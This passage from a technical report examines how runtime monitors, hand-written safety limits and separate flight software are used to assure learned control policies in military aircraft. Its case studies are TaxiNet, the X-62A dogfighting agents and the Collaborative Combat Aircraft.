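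Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests were representative, the 3/n bound shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 recoveries fail. The crash rate also depends on how often the main controller needs rescuing. If a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flying hours, the bound implies less than one crash in 56 million hours. If a learned policy needed rescuing every ten hours, the same monitor could allow a crash every 5,600 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore warn that a monitor doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

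### TaxiNet and the shadow on the runway

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried putting a trusted monitor around a learned component. Boeing supplied TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, using images from a camera on the right wing. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into steering commands. TaxiNet therefore combines learned perception with explicit control, though the controller doesn't search over actions.

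In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used a flight simulator to search for failures in TaxiNet. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley members of the team which images it had used for training, so they had no hints about where the network might be weak. Their software varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline and had to get within 1.5 metres of it in ten seconds, then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

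In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet succeeded in 55% and left the runway in 9%. It did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed and the painted markings disappeared. It also performed erratically on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. The aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped.

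They also reran the failed cases with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, so the fault was in the network, not the steering code.

Retraining helped, but not evenly:

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
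| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version usually stayed on the runway at the crossing but still strayed several metres from the centreline, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team added images of the crossing and further trained the network that had succeeded 82% of the time. Its success rate fell to 73%, which shows why testers have to recheck a network's whole behaviour after retraining. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but they note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing doesn't intend to deploy.

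### The monitor around TaxiNet

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company that worked on the programme with Stanford and others, cited certification as a reason for its approach. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) describes the same obstacles discussed earlier, which meant that his Collins team could not rely on traceability, code coverage or, as yet, formal verification. The team therefore kept the network and surrounded it with software that it could verify.

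Their safety layer estimates the aircraft's position in three ways that don't involve the network. It uses GPS by default, conventional image processing to find the centreline if GPS is missing or less accurate, and inertial sensors if both fail. It uses this estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids needless stops on a runway. The team generated the code that chooses among the monitors and commands from formal specifications, with proofs that the code meets them.

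To test the layer, the engineers deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and then had it steer at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe, and it did so again at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that these demonstrations took place in a flight simulator. They show that the layer can catch a bad network, but not how often it would, because Cofer gives no rate of missed interventions or false stops.

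The monitor can work with a rougher estimate of the aircraft's position than the network must provide, so GPS and ordinary image processing may be enough for the monitor even if they can't replace the network. An error of 5 metres would be too large for tracking a centreline to within 1.5 metres, but may be small enough for keeping the aircraft on a wide runway. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. The runway case has an advantage because stopping there is usually safe.

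The programme's next problem was avoiding other aircraft in flight, where an aircraft can't stop. Formal verification showed that a network for this task sometimes failed to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance (Cofer, 2023). The Collins and Boeing team also flight-tested a collision avoidance network under runtime assurance (cited in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

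### Combining learning with symbolic reasoning

In June 2022 DARPA launched Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a programme that aims to make the main system itself easier to trust. It combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which applies written rules to explicit facts. For example, a network could label the objects in an aerial image, and a rule could reject a label that puts a truck in the middle of a lake.

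DARPA (2022) gave a reason close to the hypothesis. It argued that machine learning lacks transparency and robustness, while systems built on symbolic reasoning "can be assured" but handle real-world uncertainty poorly. On this view, developers who choose explicit systems for assurance sacrifice performance, and a hybrid might avoid the trade-off.

DARPA chose four teams in 2023 for the three-phase programme, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects*. DARPA's announcements give goals but no test results, and it is unclear whether any of the hybrids has since proved easier to assure than a network behind a monitor. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, defined trust as confidence that a system can perform "an underspecified task". Monitors are hardest to write for such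 tasks because engineers can't state the limit the monitor should enforce.

### Where monitors fall short

A monitor depends on its sensors. Auto GCAS needs to know where the aircraft is and which way up it is. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Designers prevent this by checking the sensor data and blocking automatic recoveries if a supporting system has failed, which leaves the pilot to fly without Auto GCAS's protection. An uncrewed aircraft with a learned policy might have nobody to take over, and in a war the enemy will try to jam its GPS.

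The backup can also have problems, especially when several monitors conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, which builds on Auto GCAS, deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. A single system that accounts for both dangers could find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

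Engineers lack a similar monitor to prevent attacks on the wrong target. They can calculate an aircraft's distance to the ground, but they have no formula for how close a weapon is to attacking a civilian vehicle. A second recognition network could check the first, but it would need the same assurance, and the same camouflage might fool both. The backup is often easy for an uncrewed aircraft, which can hold fire, but holding fire isn't safe for a ship with a missile approaching.

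*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends monitoring beyond collisions by checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. A military version could enforce Directive 3000.09's limits on time and area. This would contain the harm from a recognition error, but it would not prevent the system from mistaking a tractor for a tank inside the permitted area.

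Defenders of runtime assurance can accept most of this, because they don't expect a monitor to do everything. Hobbs and colleagues stress that it separates safety from performance, so verifying the monitor gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers needn't repeat the work after each update. In answer to Cofer's worry about complicated backups, they say a backup can be an unverified network if it only proposes escape paths and a trusted program simulates each path before accepting it. Engineers then have to trust the simulation but not the network. If the network fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed.

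In December 2025, Shield AI described a project to put several monitors around its Hivemind software in line with ASTM F3269. The company is working with a firm led by Mark Skoog, who worked on Auto GCAS at NASA. Shield AI says it wants Hivemind to fly on aircraft for which airworthiness is critical, so certification is affecting what the company builds around the mission software without requiring it to remove the learned parts.

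Civil taxiing systems have also moved from simulators to real runways. In 2025, Boeing tested automatic taxiing on a single-engine Cessna at a NASA site in California, with pilots on board who largely kept their hands off the controls (Boeing, 2025). Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, describes demonstrations there of a machine-learning system, part of a project with the European regulator to work out what certification should require.

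## The X-62A: a learned dogfighting policy in a real fighter

In September 2023, a learned policy flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against another F-16 flown by a human pilot. A wrong turn could have killed people in both aircraft. The flights count against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that assurance requirements keep learned policies out of dangerous control tasks altogether. But they were experiments, with hand-written limits on the policy and two pilots on board who could switch it off.

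### A tournament in a simulator

DARPA started with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in which eight teams built software agents to fly simulated F-16s in close-range, guns-only combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) reports that proposals ranged from rule-based systems to end-to-end machine learning. Explicit planners were also an option, since researchers had treated air combat as an optimisation problem since the 1950s, but they often had to simplify their model of the aircraft or the method to get an answer in reasonable time.

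The final of the AlphaDogfight Trials took place on 18–20 August 2020. The teams fought agents built by the organisers on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four went into a knockout on the third. Heron Systems, a Maryland software company, beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the deciding match. Its agent then won all five engagements, each from a neutral starting position, against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports the results by team, not by method, so they can't be used to compare rules or planners with learning.

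The agent had several advantages over the pilot. It received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. The gun fired no bullets, and an aircraft took damage whenever it was 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its opponent and inside a two-degree cone from the opponent's nose. This rule suits software that can make precise aiming adjustments 50 times a second. Heron's agent won largely with head-on shots, a difficult technique that fighter pilots don't typically use, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered a competing agent. The pilot also flew in a virtual-reality headset, which isn't how pilots usually train.

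### Three policies and a selector

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, came second and also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0. It consists of four neural networks in two levels. Ten times a second, the upper-level network selects which of the three lower-level policies is in control. The selected policy turns the state of both aircraft into throttle and flight-control commands 50 times a second. None of the four searches ahead during the fight.

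The simulator gave rewards for damage, which an untrained policy almost never inflicts. Pope and colleagues therefore added other rewards and penalties, with advice from fighter pilots. The "control zone" policy learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. Two "shooter" policies learned to attack from any direction, one more aggressively than the other.

| Reward or penalty for | Control zone | Shooters | Selector |
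| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing the nose at the opponent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Getting behind the opponent | Yes | No | No |
| Having the opponent in the gun's range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being in the opponent's gun range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flying too low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Getting too close from behind | Yes | No | No |

An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight. To keep the policies well above that, the penalty at height h (in feet) was

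4 / (1 + e^((h − 1,300)/20))

which comes to 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200 feet.

The training method, called soft actor-critic, uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow each action. Training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. It also adds a bonus for randomness, so the policy keeps trying alternatives. Overall, training maximises the expected sum of r + αH over all steps, where r is the reward, H measures how random the policy's choice is, and α sets the size of the bonus.

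The engineers trained the three lower policies first, for up to a month each, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. The first opponents were easy scripted aircraft, and later ones included earlier versions of PHANG-MAN. During training, the agent more often faced opponents that could still beat it.

Two of the team's problems matter for assurance. Each lower policy had learned to avoid the ground, but the selector could still have learned to switch between them in ways that brought the aircraft too low, so it needed its own height penalty. Testing each learned part separately would therefore not have been enough. The same network also gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one part in a million, but they accumulated over thousands of steps and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team reduced the effect by truncating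 the networks' numerical inputs and outputs. Even a frozen network may need retesting if the aircraft gets a new processor.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

The trials led up to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* quotes Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE in 2021, as saying that earlier efforts were "brittle" outside simulation because some solutions relied on quirks of the simulator. ACE had planned to fly small aircraft first, but skipped that stage because the Air Force Test Pilot School had the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft.

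According to DARPA (2023), four developers flew different agents on the X-62A against simulated opponents in December 2022. One of the developers was Shield AI, which had bought Heron. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations (SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023)).

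Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. An F-16 is unstable without its flight-control software, which takes a pilot's stick movements as inputs and calculates how to move the control surfaces. The X-62A kept conventional flight controls between the agent and those surfaces, so the system used a learned policy but was not learned end to end. The agent also didn't have to find the other aircraft from sensor data.

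Between December 2022 and September 2023, the programme made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and pilots could switch between versions in the air. In the engagements with a crewed F-16, the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, or just over a second apart if that was the closing speed.

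ACE used machine learning partly because the task suited it. Daniela Rus of MIT, an academic partner in ACE, said that machine learning suits changing situations for which robust rules are hard to write (The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*). But DARPA and the Test Pilot School also chose dogfighting because they wanted a hard problem to test machine learning on. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called it "the problem to solve so we could start testing" such systems in the air. The choice of a learned policy is therefore weak evidence of what engineers would pick if they had to get a product certified.

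### Limits around the policy

Several layers separated a bad command from an accident:

- Flight envelope limits kept the aircraft within permitted manoeuvres.
- Collision avoidance software guarded against hitting the ground or another aircraft.
- Training rules, which human pilots also follow in mock combat, set out what counted as safe and acceptable conduct. Engineers put them into software.
- Safety pilots could disengage the agent with a switch that worked independently of it.

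The first two belonged to what the team called "safety trips", a form of the runtime assurance described earlier. The weapons were simulated.

The team also tried to remove dangerous behaviour before flight. Hefron said that the agents consistently beat human pilots in early simulations, which had no rule against overloading the airframe (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). Some of those wins may have depended on turns that would have damaged a real F-16. The team added the structural limits and trained the agents by rewarding correct behaviour and penalising mistakes. Agents moved to live flight only once they were routinely safe in simulation. Johns Hopkins APL, which built the software connecting the agents to the aircraft, also monitored compliance with the training rules before flights.

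For the earlier trials, Lockheed's engineers found such faults by recording how often each training opponent drove their agent into the altitude floor. A high count against one opponent showed that the agent needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics.

A penalty in training is weaker than a limit in flight, however, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. PHANG-MAN's selector could gain 5 points a step for a well-aimed shot and lose at most 4 for flying too low, so in principle training could favour a low pass that produced a good shot. The shooters, which attacked head-on, had no penalty for passing too close. Other agents flew in December 2022, and their rewards may have been better.

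Some of the best public evidence on enforcing safety limits in flight comes from a separate X-62A experiment in September 2024. A human pilot tried to push the aircraft past its safety limits, and a filter based on barrier functions had to stop him. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter succeeded at all 14 test points. This supports the idea that a filter can restrain whatever is flying the aircraft, though a learned policy might find combinations of commands that a human pilot wouldn't try.

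### What 21 flights can show

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said the agents broke no training rules in the campaign (The Debrief, *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*).

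If all 21 flights had used the same software and been independent, with no takeovers or broken rules, the bound for failure-free testing would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of such failures is below about 13% per flight, or one in eight.

Neither condition held. The software changed almost daily, so some versions may have flown only once, and one clean flight rules out only failure rates above 95%. The flights also shared an aircraft, a test range and a deliberately gradual build-up. Each flight contained several engagements, which gives more data, but engagements on the same day with the same agent are far from independent. Also, 21 may be the wrong number for the dogfights, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights came before them.

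The record may also reflect the safety layers as much as the policy. Officials have said that the pilots didn't intervene, which leaves open how often the automatic limits did. If the limits corrected the agent ten times a flight, they would be working well, but the agent would be unreliable without them. For the next stage, an aircraft without a pilot, the number of automatic corrections would be more useful than the number of pilot takeovers.

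Combat performance is also uncertain because the military withheld the dogfight results for national security reasons. After about two dozen more flights, Copp (2024) reported in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that some versions were already beating human pilots. On one of those flights, in May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat while the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 1,000 feet of each other.

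The flights show that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft, and that a test organisation can change such agents quickly without an accident. Estimating the reliability of any particular agent would require many more flights without changing its software.

### Permission to experiment

In April 2024, after the flights, Valpiani said there was "not currently a civil or military pathway" to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. He named understandability and verification as the obstacles, which are also obstacles under the airworthiness standards.

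The X-62A could fly learned agents because the approval didn't depend on understanding each one. An official quoted by AFRL said that the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. Ordinary certification would make daily changes to flight-critical software nearly impossible.

The X-62A fits the weaker version of the hypothesis better than the strong one. Engineers could use a learned policy, but assurance requirements determined what they built around it and who had to sit in the cockpit. The X-62A does not refute the strong version, though, because nobody certified its agents for unsupervised service.

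ACE also studied operator trust. Its researchers flew pilots in jet trainers fitted with sensors that recorded the pilots' physiological responses, to see whether they trusted the agent while they concentrated on managing the battle. Valpiani defined trust as whether an agent achieves its objectives while complying with the written norms. By that definition, trust and assurance require much the same evidence.

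### Real sensors

Valpiani later said that the X-62A agents had "perfect" information (Aerospace America). Search estimates that the state of an opposing aircraft fits in fewer than 100 numbers, while sensors may produce megabits of data every second. Radar can give ambiguous readings of distance and speed, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against the sky. Designers have to decide how much processing conventional software should do before the data reaches a policy.

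In 2025, the German defence company Helsing tested Centaur, an agent that used sensor data and had been trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June, with a safety pilot ready to take over. It manoeuvred for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire, but the pilot made the final decision to shoot. Helsing (2025) reports that the project went from concept to flight in less than six months.

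To test Centaur, the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and cut off the data from command and control (ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025)). Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports three flights, only the third against a real aircraft, a crewed Gripen D. It also describes a pilot following Centaur's commands, which seems to conflict with Helsing's account of full machine control. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities", but three flights are far too few to test that. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the work as a concept study, and the companies announced no date for operational use.

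Later X-62A flights tested how well training in simulation transfers to a real aircraft. In autumn 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin flew at least five agents that had learned to dodge missiles in simplified simulations. The simulations were randomised so that real flight would fall within the range of conditions the agents had already met. The missiles were simulated in flight too. Most manoeuvres looked familiar, but one agent banked right and pushed the nose down to go left, lifting the crew out of their seats (Aerospace America). An unfamiliar manoeuvre may be a good one, but it makes the agent harder for a human wingman to predict. The project also tested algorithms that measure how closely an agent's real flying matches its simulated performance (The Aviationist, 2026).

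In April 2026 the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not the number of failed attempts. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel test that month of stricter safety rules to keep an agent within limits set by the user, so the hand-written layer was still growing as the agents took on more tasks.

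DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is moving from the one-off X-62A to F-16s with the standard sensors and software of the operational fleet. DARPA (2026) announced the first flights under an agent's control in July. A pilot takes off and lands, and can switch between human and AI control at any time. DARPA plans to start with dogfights and build up to four-against-four combat beyond visual range and under electronic attack. Valpiani, who managed the programme until that month, said "many hard questions remain" about how well such agents perform and how far anyone can trust them. After the tests, DARPA intends to pass the agents to the Air Force's programme for uncrewed combat aircraft.

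## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: separate flight and mission software

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Unlike the X-62A, they are going into production. Each has two sets of control software, often from different companies. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy decides how to carry out its task. This separation is a large-scale example of the code isolation that the Pentagon's testing guidance describes.

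### From Skyborg to a common interface

The design grew out of Skyborg, an Air Force programme for software that could fly more than one type of drone. Skyborg's "autonomy core system" first flew on 29 April 2021, on a small jet drone in Florida. C4ISRNET's *The Air Force’s first Skyborg autonomous drone prototype made its first flight* (2021) reports that the system obeyed navigation commands, reacted to geofences (boundaries on a map) and kept to the aircraft's flight limits. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg successfully integrates into Orange Flag large force test event* reports that in a later test on the larger MQ-20, the operator handed control to the software only after a safety pilot had reached steady, level flight. In October 2021, the software flew two MQ-20s, which exchanged data to coordinate their movements.

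In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build CCA prototypes. Five other contracts, with companies it didn't name, covered mission software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that the Air Force confirmed two of the suppliers in February 2026. Collins Aerospace was testing its Sidekick software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Shield AI was preparing to test Hivemind, which had earlier flown on the X-62A, on Anduril's YFQ-44A.

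The two kinds of software communicate through a government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The aircraft's manufacturer supplies flight autonomy that accepts commands in the A-GRA format, and any company can write mission software that sends them. The government's partners also provide reference code and a development kit, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The Air Force published the standard in July 2026. Because the standard is meant to connect programs, suppliers can presumably write mission software that chooses commands using rules, search or a trained network.

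### From the operator to the control surfaces

Sidekick first flew the YFQ-42A in February 2026. An operator switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console and sent commands, which the aircraft carried out for more than four hours. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports high accuracy but gives no figures. Even four hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that failures happen less often than about once every 80 minutes.

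In combat, the operator would usually be a pilot in a nearby fighter. Suppose that pilot orders a CCA to intercept an approaching aircraft. Public statements from the Air Force and the companies account for most of what happens next:

| Stage | What happens to the order | Limits applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human operator | Sets the task and decides whether to fire | Choice of target, use of weapons |
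| Mission autonomy | Chooses a route and manoeuvres, and sends commands through the A-GRA interface | No-fly zones, parameters set by the pilot |
| Flight autonomy | Turns the commands into movements of the control surfaces | Stress on the airframe and other flight limits |

Only a human may decide to release a weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. After that decision, the aircraft can run the launch sequence itself "within pilot-defined parameters". It is unclear whether a separate lock blocks the launch until the pilot consents or the mission software simply waits for consent.

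Shield AI says Hivemind can reroute an aircraft around no-fly zones, so the mission software enforces at least some geographic limits. The flight software may check the same boundaries independently, but neither company described such a check when announcing the tests. Without one, a fault in the mission software could send an aircraft across a border even if the aircraft stayed within every flight limit.

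The flight limits are better documented for the YFQ-42A. General Atomics' aircraft president, David Alexander, said that "you put all the limits on the commands" and then scale them with speed (Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). For example, suppose an aircraft stalls below 120 knots in level flight. Its maximum lift grows with the square of its speed, so at 240 knots its wings can support four times its weight, which allows a 4g turn. At 360 knots they could produce 9g, but the airframe may be built for only 7g. If the mission software requests 8g, the flight software should reduce this to 4g at 240 knots and 7g at 360 knots.

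The flight software can do this whether a planner or a learned policy made the request, but it needs the aircraft's correct weight. If the aircraft is 20% heavier than the weight the software uses, its wings can produce only enough lift for 3.3g at 240 knots, and a 4g command would stall it.

On 24 February the YFQ-44A used two mission programs in one flight. It took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril's own Lattice software then repeated them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The flight software can evidently fly simple legs alone, since the aircraft reached the set point before Hivemind took over. It might therefore be a useful backup if a mission program fails, though something would still have to detect the failure.

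### An autopilot with 43 flights

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The Air Force and General Atomics investigated together. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Test flights resumed in May with corrected software.

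The fault was in the flight software, which is supposed to be the dependable part of the split. Alexander told Trimble that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but that the CCA needed a new one for hard manoeuvres, which had flown only about 43 times. Forty-three flights without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 7% per flight.

Trimble calls the new software a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. This type of autopilot starts with the desired motion and uses equations for how the aircraft responds to calculate the control movements that would produce it. These equations are a written model of the aircraft, and a wrong number in the model produces wrong control movements. The investigators could trace the crash to specific quantities and correct the software in about six weeks, which is the advantage testers expect from explicit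 software. But being able to read the model didn't prevent the crash. Replacing Sidekick with another mission program wouldn't have prevented it either, because every mission program on that aircraft relies on the same autopilot.

### What is inside Sidekick and Hivemind

The announcements of the February tests don't describe any part of either program as a behaviour tree, a planner or a learned policy. A behaviour tree is a hand-written branching structure that checks conditions to pick the next routine, such as returning to base when fuel is low. Software could use any of the three to follow a route around a no-fly zone.

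Shield AI has disclosed more about Hivemind in general. Its *World's Best AI Pilot* describes software that builds a map from sensor data and then tells the autopilot where to go, which sounds like conventional mapping and route planning. But Shield AI (2022) also says that Hivemind "can be trained" for new missions by supplying new models and simulated scenarios. Contrary Research's *Shield AI*, a profile written for investors, reports that Hivemind uses algorithms for planning, mapping and estimating the aircraft's state, and reinforcement learning to find winning strategies. Hivemind therefore probably combines explicit planning with learned policies. The version on the YFQ-44A might not include a learned policy, however, since the company could leave it out.

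There is less evidence about Sidekick's design. According to Janes, Collins launched it as a standalone system for coordinated decisions across crewed and uncrewed aircraft, a purpose that a planner or a network could serve equally well. Collins also built the monitor around the TaxiNet network, so its engineers know how to contain a learned component, but that is no evidence that Sidekick has one.

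### Competition, speed and airworthiness

The Air Force's main reasons for the split are competition and speed. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* argues that A-GRA prevents dependence on a single supplier and lets the service adopt the best algorithms quickly. Colonel John Dayton gave the same reasons in August 2025 and said that replacing the operator's interface had once taken four months but now took less than five hours in the laboratory (Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*).

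Some official statements also mention safety approval. The U.S. Air Force's slide set *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) lists minimising the airworthiness impact of deploying new capabilities as one benefit of A-GRA. *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the service's announcement of the standard's release, says that separating mission systems from safety-critical ones allows rapid updates "without impacting airworthiness".

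General John Lamontagne, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, wants to extend the separation of flight and mission software to almost every aircraft. Some older types go 18 months between software updates. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes Faster Software Updates for More Aircraft* explains that with the separation, contractors don't have to revalidate the whole system for each update.

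The Air Force therefore gives certification as one of its reasons for separating flight and mission software, mostly because certification causes delay. It doesn't mention learned policies in any of these statements. The separation fits the weaker hypothesis, that assurance determines where developers can use learning, but a service that cared only about competition would have wanted much the same interface, so the case doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

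### Production before the choice of software

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered production versions of both the FQ-42 and the FQ-44, with at least 150 aircraft due by the end of the decade. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the April crash was not a factor in the decision (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*). By September the goal had grown to at least 500 CCAs by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

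The U.S. Air Force bought the mission software separately from the aircraft. Its announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, names a pool of six suppliers, three of which (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) received funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027, a year after it ordered the aircraft. It was evidently willing to commit to an airframe without knowing which software would make the tactical decisions.

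Weapons tests have moved quickly too. The YFQ-44A carried inert missiles in February and fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a virtual target in July. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril as saying that Lattice received a target track, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired. The test therefore exercised the chain of command and the launch, but did not show whether the aircraft could find or identify a real target. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported on 2 December that the YFQ-42A had since launched the same type of missile from its internal bay.

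A CCA used this way is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because an operator selects the target. It is therefore exempt from the senior review, regardless of how much of its mission software is learned.

### How much authority the mission software has

The split should make it easier to put a learned policy on a CCA, because engineers can retrain the policy without changing the flight software. Learning can still be used for major tasks, since mission software can choose routes and manoeuvres. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit experimenting with CCAs, calls it "essentially the pilot in the seat". It has no authority to exceed the flight limits or to decide to fire.

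However, some commands within the flight limits are still dangerous. If a CCA is flying 300 metres to the side of a crewed fighter, a 5g turn towards the fighter would close that gap in under four seconds without overstressing the CCA. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Jensen lists staying in an assigned space and avoiding other aircraft among the basics that the AI pilots must master first. This suggests that the mission software is at least partly responsible for both. If so, an update to it could endanger a crewed fighter even if the flight software still worked correctly. The X-62A had separate collision avoidance software, but it is unclear whether CCAs do.

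Losing a CCA could also be catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, which sets the threshold at a loss of $10 million. The aircraft's price is classified, but the Air Force's target is roughly $30 million or less. A learned policy that could crash the aircraft might therefore still require the analysis tasks that are hard to complete for learned software, unless the aircraft costs much less than the target or has several independent safeguards. The policy would also need operational testing, and the Pentagon's manual has no procedures for such testing of policies trained with reinforcement learning.

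Operators may also push suppliers towards explicit planners because they want to understand the software's decisions. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, wants pilots to be able to follow those decisions intuitively. Jensen hopes to question a language model after each flight about what the autonomy did and why. The model could base its answers on a planner's records. If it had only a learned policy's inputs and actions, it could produce a plausible explanation unrelated to the policy's calculation.

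The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets operators' needs, so suppliers have a financial reason to use whichever performs better, a planner or a learned policy. The competition that ends in summer 2027 could be a good test of the hypothesis, but only if the Air Force or the suppliers disclose how the competing programs choose their actions.

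## Uncrewed ships and the collision rules at sea

Uncrewed naval ships have to follow the same written traffic rules as crewed vessels. Engineers have published two methods of making naval drone boats follow those rules, MOOS-IvP and CARACaS, in enough detail to work through by hand. Both are explicit planners, and their developers justified them mainly by the traffic rules and the limits of onboard computers.

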